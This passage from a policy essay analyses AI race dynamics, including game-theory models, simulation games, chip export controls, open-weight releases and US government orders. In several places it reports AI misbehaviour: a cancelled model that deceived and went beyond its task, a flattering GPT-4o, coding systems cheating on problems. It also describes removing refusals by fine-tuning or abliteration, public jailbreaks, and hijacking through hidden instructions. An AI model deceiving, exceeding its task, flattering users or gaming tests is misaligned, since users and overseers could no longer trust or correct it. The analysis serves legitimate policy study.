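*Safety Not Guaranteed* also differs from *Racing to the Precipice* on close races. In the earlier model, a neck-and-neck race is the most dangerous kind because a gap of zero leaves no room for precautions. In the later model, states can wait, and a highly hostile state that is slightly behind may gamble on an unsafe system because it sees no other way to win. If it draws level, it has a fair chance without gambling, and the shared risk falls. When the rival is less hostile, or too weak to have much hope of winning, the risk rises if it catches up. This complicates the common claim that a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful,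 because the lead also affects how desperate the rival is.

### If disaster is far worse than defeat

Some people think that losing control of a system much more capable than humans would be far worse than losing to a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this idea in a model of two states that either race or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning.

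In a simplified version of the argument, two evenly matched states compete for a prize worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser. A state that races while the other pauses is sure to finish first, but racing carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that means a loss of C for each state. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.15C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. Neither will break the pause if C is above about 2.3, meaning that catastrophe is a little more than twice as bad as victory is good. But a state that expects its rival to race gains nothing by pausing alone, because it faces the same danger and gives up its chance of winning. The states can therefore end up in either a stable pause or a stable race, depending on whether they trust each other.

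In the full model, Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is easier to sustain when winning brings less advantage, and that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly even. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes a pause easier to sustain, because it gives states less reason to race. They also describe a case in which the leader pauses out of fear while a less fearful follower continues, seeing an opportunity.

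The 15 per cent figure is the weak point. It comes from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely, and a government that put it at 1 per cent would need a C of 49 before it kept to the pause in the simplified example. Two of the researchers who wrote the paper also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Still, the paper corrects a common mistake. The race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, only if leaders fear defeat enough compared with disaster. People often describe it as one without that condition, but leaders' beliefs could change.

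### What players do in simulated races

Researchers use exercises with human players to study how people behave when their choices can't be reduced to a single number. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Typically, eight to twelve players form four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years, and the teams commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's. They divide their research effort, take up to two policy actions and can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice, and the last roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

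In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy this AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. The players were aware of the danger. In at least 25 of the games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players in the role of companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it in their own research until the end.

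Some teams did pause earlier, before they reached the most advanced systems, and those games often went better. Players rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, at least one well-resourced team usually broke the agreement in secret. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In others, several teams finished on the same turn and each rolled separately for safety, so one careless team could ruin the outcome for all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by contrast, warns that at most one party could win a race to AGI or superintelligence. If the games are a better guide, the second-placed developer's precautions matter as much as the leader's.

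Role-play cannot show how likely any of this is. Players face no real consequences for deploying an unsafe AI, and a team may see little point in waiting on the last turn of a game. The same three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote up the lessons, and they had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. They also deliberately made AI progress fast in the game. Most players were from Europe and North America, so the finding that China's government took safety at least as seriously as the American one reflects how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders. Such exercises can still reveal where a plan is likely to fail, for example when an agreement has no way of catching a team that cheats.

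Some newer simulations replace human players with AI models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with more than 300 turns in total. Such games are easier to repeat under varied conditions than games that need busy officials. But these games were about nuclear crises and involved no race to develop AI, so they provide little evidence about when a developer would stop to test. A language model playing a president may also mostly reproduce what people have written about presidents.

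### What companies have done

OpenAI made the choice that every team in Intelligence Rising refused when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). It had planned to launch the model in October, and the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a company in a hurry, which had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before.

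In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) reports the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave for scrapping the model. It had done badly on alignment tests, and was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do to finish a task. OpenAI had also recently paused development of other models over similar concerns.

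A competitive company can therefore choose caution, at least when it gives up little by doing so. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation set it back only weeks. The harm would also have fallen largely on OpenAI itself, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for an agent that lies to them. In the race models, by contrast, a disaster hurts everybody, and the developer bears only part of the harm. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what a company would do if its model were valuable to sell and dangerous mainly to strangers. Researchers can also keep learning from a model that the company doesn't release. Jackson gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit, but objects that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision. The next company to face one may be losing money, or may have no other model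 to sell.

In 2023 and 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a framework for handling extreme risks, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted that the companies had made little visible progress towards a common standard. By 2025 all three policies said that the company might relax its safeguards if others did so, as Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

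A company might understandably make its safety promises conditional on its competitors' behavior. If it promised to stop regardless of what they did, it might lose the market to the least careful of them. A conditional promise can even encourage restraint, if each company knows that its own carelessness will release the others. But it works badly when companies cannot see what their competitors are doing. A company that wrongly believes a rival has relaxed its safeguards may relax its own, which would give its rivals a real reason to follow. This is one argument for slowing down together, as the companies later called for.

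### Brundage and Kreps on the speed of the race

Brundage thinks companies were already cutting corners in 2025. Outside testers once had months with some new models, but by then they typically had a few days to a few weeks. He accepts that more efficient testing explains part of the change. But if it explained all of it, companies would have fixed more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely available coding systems cheated on programming problems. He also cites RAND's finding that the leading companies were years from being able to protect their models against the most capable state hackers, though they expected to build extremely capable systems sooner.

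He worries more about armed forces using AI developed in this way. Automated systems on two sides could escalate a clash before any human understood it. A government might also attack because it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Rapid progress would give it only weeks or months to check whether this was true, so he considers the speed of the race a danger in itself.

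The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that reaching AGI sooner might be safer. She considers the period before AGI arrives the most dangerous, because governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. They assume the worst, arm themselves and misread each other. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. If AGI came sooner, and governments could follow its progress through published test results and the amount of compute developers were using, the period of confusion would be shorter. Leaders might then use AGI itself to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

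Shortening a dangerous period reduces the total risk only if the annual risk does not rise too much. If a ten-year race has a 1 per cent chance of war each year, the total risk is a little under 10 per cent. Doing the same work in five years lowers the total only if the annual risk stays below about 2 per cent. Brundage gives reasons to think the annual risk would rise, since faster progress leaves less time to test systems, set up hotlines or check an alarming report. Kreps does not estimate how much it would change.

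The case for acceleration also depends on openness, which fast competition tends to discourage. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides could end up at a disadvantage. Even if both states were open, the result from Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests that openness would help most when the end of the race was distant and uncertain. Near the end of a highly decisive race, two states that could see they were level would have the strongest reason to cut corners. The Emery-Xu model deals with accidents, though, while Kreps is mainly concerned with wars that start from a misunderstanding. Openness could make accidents more likely even as it makes such wars less likely.

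The two also assumed very different timetables. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so acceleration could remove many years of confusion. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Judging by what AI agents could do in late 2026, progress has been closer to Brundage's timetable. If that continues, acceleration could remove only a few years of confusion. The confusion also might not end when AGI arrived, since a government could know exactly what a rival's system could do and still not know how the rival meant to use it. Governments that accept Kreps's diagnosis can reduce the confusion directly, by sharing test results or information about compute, without pushing developers to go faster.

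## Whether a lead buys time for safety

In the race models, a developer that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. Many people who want the United States to stay ahead of China conclude that the country should first widen the gap, then use part of its lead to make AI safe. Whether that would work depends on the kind of lead, how long it lasts and what the leader does with it.

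### Three kinds of lead

A country can lead in its models, in its compute or in how it uses AI. Analysts usually measure a lead in models by how many months a rival needs to reach a level the leader has already reached, and a lead in compute as a ratio or a share of the world's chips. No single number measures use, which depends on what armies, factories and laboratories do with the technology. One kind of lead can exist without another. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes a future in which Chinese models trail American ones slightly, but the balance of power shifts towards China because it puts its models to use sooner.

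The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could dominate the rest of the world. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a narrower idea, "decisive military advantage", for what the first state to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) might gain over the others. Under the paper's two conditions, the jump in military capability must be so sudden that rivals cannot match it or interfere in time, and it must defeat their nuclear deterrents, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons cannot be dominated. A few months' lead in finding software flaws meets neither condition, though it could still matter a great deal to organizations such as banks.

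### The argument for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In a passage quoted by Katzke and Futerman, he expected superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He thought a comfortable lead over China would let the United States use part of that lead for safety work at the most dangerous stage.

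Anthropic makes a less dramatic version of the argument, describing the competition as a contest with no finish line. It thinks the right policies could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI. If Chinese companies are close behind, Anthropic argues, American companies will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the controls it recommends, so its figures need checking.

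Both versions rely on four premises:

1. The lead is real, and long enough for useful safety work.
2. The leader will spend it on caution.
3. Seeking the lead does not speed up the rival.
4. The leader can tell when a system is safe.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In spring 2026, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind American ones. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found that the closest American match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. To compare the models, CAISI used item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that a model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − δ))) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the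 results.

DeepSeek's own choice of tests had suggested a gap of two months. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some unpublished ones, whose answers are harder for a developer to train a model on. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public mathematics competition, the scores were 97 and 100.

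In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, but K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It was much weaker at mathematics and cyberattacks. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in a mathematics test on which some American models came close to 90. British and American testers reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

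Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer on some measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from when a closed model on public sale first reached a score to when a developer published the weights of a model with the same score. For K3.1 Pro the gap was 64 days on 4 November and had grown to 93 days by 3 December, because the lag lengthens daily until a better open-weight model appears. The gap is probably longer for cyberattacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. In July the institute had estimated the open-weight lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and it thinks that estimate has broadly held since.

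Estimates of the lead can also depend on the test. K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on an older version of one well-known index, but twelfth on a new version with more private tests and harder engineering tasks. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), 祁 (2026), who runs an AI start-up, thinks that the new ranking exposes a real weakness. 祁 suspects that American companies are pulling away because their models now help to build the next ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

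Two to eight months is a reasonable range for the lead in late 2026, not counting models that companies have built but not released. AI also progresses more in a month than it used to. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 estimates that the length of software task an AI can handle doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model from a developer eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long as the leader's can.

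### What a three-month pause would cost

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and stops improving its models for three months to study a fault. The rival makes three months of progress in that time, so the leader restarts with a five-month lead. The table shows what happens if one of these assumptions changes, with all progress counted in months at the original pace.

| What happens | Rival's progress during the pause | Leader's position at the restart |
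| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else changes | 3 | 5 ahead |
| The rival steals the model on the first day | 8 at once, then 3 | 3 behind |
| Half of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader | 1.5 | 6.5 ahead |
| AI-assisted research doubles the pace on both sides | 6 | 2 ahead |

Theft does the most damage, although a rival short of chips might struggle to run the stolen model or improve it at full speed. If research runs twice as fast, the remaining two-month lead lasts only one calendar month. If the speed-up helps only the leader, and only once it restarts, the leader has five months of its lead left and regains the full eight after three more months.

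The third row reflects an argument in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), which separates what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get by smuggling American chips or learning from American models. A pause would eventually slow the second kind of progress too, so today's gap is a poor guide to how fast China would catch up with a leader that had stopped. The row optimistically assumes that copying brings nothing new once the leader stops, but a rival could go on learning for some time from models already on sale.

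The estimated size of the lead matters at least as much. With Raschka's gap of about three months, the same pause would use up the whole lead even without any theft or acceleration. But a company can also test one model while it trains the next. If it delays only the release, it loses customers but much less of its research lead.

### Would the leader use the time well?

Several American companies share the national lead. In the new ranking that 祁 discusses, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62 each, and K3.1 Pro scored 47. If Anthropic stopped for three months, OpenAI and Google would probably overtake it before any Chinese company did. The government could impose the same delay on all three, but Anthropic's paper doesn't propose that. It recommends tighter chip controls, action against companies that copy American models, and more exports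 of American AI.

Recent American policy gives little sign that a lead makes a government careful. The United States was ahead throughout 2025, when Trump scrapped the rule on safety tests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who told a summit in Paris that year that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". When Trump ordered early government access to powerful models in June 2026, the US lead had not grown, but Mythos had alarmed officials and made them more cautious. Supporters of a lead can reply that Washington would have been even less willing to slow down if China had been level, and two episodes are too few to show whether they are right.

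Time also helps only if the leader can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that three months of tests would catch half of the misaligned models and never flag a safe one. Of every 100 such models, 90 would pass, and ten of those would be misaligned, so testing would cut the risk from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent for a model that passes. Repeating the tests would not reduce the risk further if they missed the same models again. A pause is most useful when engineers have a known fault to repair or a better test to build.

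### Chip export controls

Washington's main tool for lengthening the lead is export controls on chips. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell China either AI chips above certain performance limits or the equipment to make them. China also cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI processors need. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 graphics processors and that a training run could need millions by 2030.

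The rules on chip exports changed several times in 2025 and 2026. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most of the world, partly to stop China from getting chips through third countries. In April the Trump administration began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and Abiri reports that Nvidia faced $8 billion in lost sales in one quarter. In May the administration withdrew the Biden limits. By August it had agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. A share of the revenue gives the government a reason to approve sales that the controls are meant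 to prevent. After Kimi K3 appeared months earlier than analysts had expected, Fortune (2026) suggested that the government might loosen its controls to help American companies stay ahead, or might try harder to hold China back.

The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in models. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened the controls. Abiri, who doubts that the controls can preserve a lead, put the existing American advantage at about ten times in 2025. The two ratios come from different studies, so comparing them does not show how much tighter controls would add.

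Some chips reach China illegally. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the servers would hold about 60,000 chips. That is more than twice as many as it took to train GPT-4, but far fewer than the millions a training run might need in 2030. Smuggling on this scale could therefore keep a rival close for now but matter much less later.

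Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in data centres in South-East Asia. When Anthropic published its paper, American export law allowed this because it covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Closing the gap would require data centre owners to find out who their customers are and what they are training, which is harder than inspecting a shipment.

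Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. Abiri cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies which found no evidence that the controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. Anthropic replies, like Kurtz-Phelan, that Beijing's push for domestic chips predates the controls, and adds that Chinese factories still produce few advanced ones. Both could be right, because research spending and patents measure effort, while Huawei's share measures output. The extra effort may succeed only after the years in which an American lead would matter most.

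Better software can also replace some hardware. In January 2025 DeepSeek matched a leading OpenAI model after a training run that cost about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors. Abiri notes that DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher. Anthropic argues that companies discover such efficiency gains by running many experiments, which themselves need compute. The leader can also copy published methods and apply them to more chips.

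A tenfold American advantage in compute has so far produced a lead of only a few months in models. Chip controls may be doing little, or Chinese developers might have caught up without them. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of chips is holding them back, which supports the second explanation. It also says that these laboratories stay close by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts and training their own models on the answers they collect. If so, stricter chip rules would have only a limited effect on the lead unless American companies also stopped the copying.

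### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant supporters of racing two assumptions: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. But they argue that any state that believes both has strong reasons not to race.

First, an American superintelligence project would risk a war, because China would see it as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not grasp what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese rival to race against. The project might stay secret, but its power use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Theft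 creates a similar problem, since China could keep pace by stealing the work, and would have more reason to attack if it could not. As in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lead wide enough for a long pause could make the rival desperate.

The other two dangers arise even if nobody attacks. An AI that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. One state could get that far ahead before others could respond only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave very little time to work out how to control it. If its makers did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over their own country, which could make a coup much easier even if the project was meant to protect democracy.

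Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, the same choice between a stable pause and a stable race that Roussel and colleagues describe. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back has an expected value of 10q and racing has an expected value of 1 + q, so a state should hold back if q is more than one in nine. But this result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back, and if it were more than 10, racing would always be the better choice.

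Katzke and Futerman also show why a government might race even when it understands the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence if they built one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision. They therefore put their hopes in verifying such an agreement.

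Their argument is stronger against Aschenbrenner than against Anthropic. They accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and a lead of a year or two in ordinary AI products would not necessarily threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent. But Anthropic also expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center", and in its favourable scenario America's "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression. A Chinese planner could easily see that as an attempt to gain a decisive advantage. The assumption that states are well informed is also doubtful. Leaders who are unsure whether superintelligence is possible have less reason to start a war over it, but also less reason to accept inspections.

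### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, criticises a cruder use of the lead, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters want to win first and regulate afterwards, because they believe every month gained does more for national security than removing any risk through regulation would. This plan works only if the lead lasts, regulation would slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than haste takes away.

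Abiri's main evidence against a lasting lead is a ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Caixin Global (2026) reports a later figure of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's annual survey of AI. These numbers make the gap look smaller than it is. On a test with a maximum score of 100, the difference between two improving models shrinks as both approach the top, even if one stays eight months behind the other. CAISI's results show this pattern, as DeepSeek nearly matched the American models on the public mathematics competition but trailed far behind them on the harder programming test.

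Falling costs and the movement of researchers, as well as scores, support the view that AI capabilities spread rapidly. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, so followers can repeat old achievements cheaply. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change employers or countries, and in 2022 nearly half of the top AI researchers had taken their first degrees in China. Rapid spread is compatible with using a lead of several months for testing, but it is much harder to reconcile with postponing regulation until the lead is secure, because rivals may never fall far enough behind.

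Rushing is also more dangerous when AI capabilities spread quickly. If a country drops its safeguards to build a model that can help design a pathogen, and others can match the model within a year, its enemies will also get that capability sooner.

Abiri's claim that regulation barely slows developers is less convincing. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, and car makers that had to cut emissions did not face a rival that might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. Evidence from China is more relevant. In 2023 its regulators dropped a plan to make every generative AI service obtain a licence before launch, but they kept compulsory algorithm filings and security assessments. Chinese developers narrowed the gap over the next two years, so those rules cannot have slowed them much. But the rules are also used to police political content, and months of testing for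 misalignment could delay a developer far more.

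## Restricting access to powerful models

To keep dangerous capabilities from criminals, a government can limit who uses a model, but the limit also keeps out honest users. A hospital abroad may buy Chinese software instead, and a university researcher who might have found a serious flaw in the model cannot study it.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights removes nearly every limit on access. A developer that runs its own model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and adds outside protections such as monitoring, account bans and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the outside protections depend on controlling access, so they cannot cover every copy once the weights are public. Anyone with the weights can often undo the refusal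 training too, for example by fine-tuning (further training that can teach the model to comply) or abliteration (finding and removing the pattern inside the network that produces refusals). A release is also permanent, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. If the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw and publishes a corrected version, criminals can keep the old one.

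The same openness benefits honest users, who can run the model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. UK AISI points out that some safety research, including part of its own, requires the weights. Open models also spread a country's technology. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that they would turn to Chinese models if the United States shut down its open-weight developers.

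Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage companies from investing in frontier models. If customers can soon get something similar free, the first developer has less time to earn back its costs. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and favours a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. OpenAI makes its money mainly from closed models, though any company in its position would face the investment problem Ball describes.

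### If Chinese developers publish anyway

American restraint may seem pointless if Chinese developers release a comparable model. The table sets out the four possibilities.

| | Chinese developers publish | Chinese developers hold back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American developers publish | Criminals can choose between two models, and the two countries compete for users abroad | Criminals gain a model they would otherwise lack, and American technology spreads with little competition |
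| American developers hold back | Criminals use the Chinese model, and Chinese technology spreads with little competition | Criminals have neither model, and users abroad pay for closed models or do without |

Whatever China does, holding models back is at least as good as publishing them for preventing misuse, while publishing is at least as good for influence. The left-hand column describes 2026. Restraint still has a benefit there, despite appearances, because Chinese models arrive later. UK AISI estimates that they lag by four to seven months in hacking ability, so an American developer that published its best model immediately would give criminals that ability months earlier, before banks and hospitals had repaired the flaws the model could find.

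Withholding a model is worth the lost influence only if it delays criminals long enough. If each extra month in criminals' hands did $2 billion of damage, and publishing brought the United States $6 billion in business and influence, withholding the model would be worthwhile only if it delayed criminals by more than three months. A five-month delay would prevent $10 billion of damage. If an equivalent Chinese model were already online, withholding would prevent no damage and still cost $6 billion. A sensible rule is to hold back the strongest models and publish those no more dangerous than what anyone can already download. This rule becomes harder to apply as the delay shrinks, because developers have to judge danger as well as general ability.

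The table leaves out two other reasons for restricting access. Chinese developers could build on published American weights, which would shorten the American lead. Publishing a misaligned model also adds danger even if an equally capable one is already public, because the new model may fail in different ways and nobody can switch off all the copies. Misuse is different in this respect, since a criminal who already has a hacking model gains little from a second one that is equally good.

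American restraint might also influence what China does. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought Beijing might soon tighten its rules because the models were becoming powerful enough to worry it. Moonshot nevertheless published the weights of Kimi K3 and later K3.1 Pro. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes such releases as a Chinese strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent. If the committee is right, Beijing has a strong reason to continue this strategy regardless of what American companies do, though it would also have to deal with the criminals its models helped.

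### How Chinese models performed in government tests

The Beijing company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, roughly level with an American model from six months earlier. GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of a model released four months earlier.

CAISI first gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as planning sabotage, and it refused most of them. It usually refused even when CAISI used public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. CAISI then gave it ten tasks with no stated criminal purpose that involved turning known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks, and it never refused. A criminal who left out the motive could therefore get a lot of help without removing any safeguards.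 GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

This comparison favours closed models, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with their external classifiers switched on. It shows what users of each model would face, but is weaker evidence of how carefully each company trained its model. However, no publicly known attack hijacked GLM-5.2 through instructions hidden in emails or documents, so a model that does little to stop criminals can still be fairly safe for an honest business.

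UK AISI and CAISI found in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either, though it was much less capable than the best American models. It gained full control of the target in none of 41 tests based on Chrome flaws, whereas the leading models did so in 20 on average. It completed the simulated attack on a company's network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best models. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in later tests, refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Real companies may be harder targets, because nobody was defending the network in at least the earlier tests.

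### What Washington can do about open weights

The US government encourages American developers to publish model weights but worries about Americans downloading Chinese models. The House committee found that Chinese models were already in wide use across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track, and that the United States had no open-weight competitor at the price and quality customers wanted. It compared the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American phone carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. The committee's recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations use.

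Tougher measures are under discussion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, a legal publication. Lawfare also reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open models should still have duties to reduce risk.

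The law limits how the government can restrict open-weight models. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave little room to regulate them. Courts may also decide that weights are a form of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers this unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) warns that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, because a developer loses control of its weights once they are public.

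### The June order on early access

Closed models are easier to restrict, and in 2026 the Trump administration began to do so. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for the order in late May, then abruptly postponed it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June set the limit at 30.

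The White House order asks agencies to design a voluntary process through which a developer can ask whether a new model meets the classified threshold for hacking ability, let the government use it for up to 30 days, and then help officials choose which partners get it next. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before the public does.

The order mainly helps prevent misuse, by giving defenders a head start. It does little to keep AI controllable, because the threshold doesn't depend on whether a model deceives its operators. How much the order reduces the American lead depends on how long each release is delayed. If American models are two to eight months ahead, a 30-day delay removes between an eighth and a half of that lead in the products customers can buy. But the developer can continue its research and use the model itself during the delay.

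### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a week after Trump signed the order. On 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the models, even inside the United States. Khawam explains that Commerce had treated access to the models as an export that needed a licence. Because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, it switched the models off for everyone.

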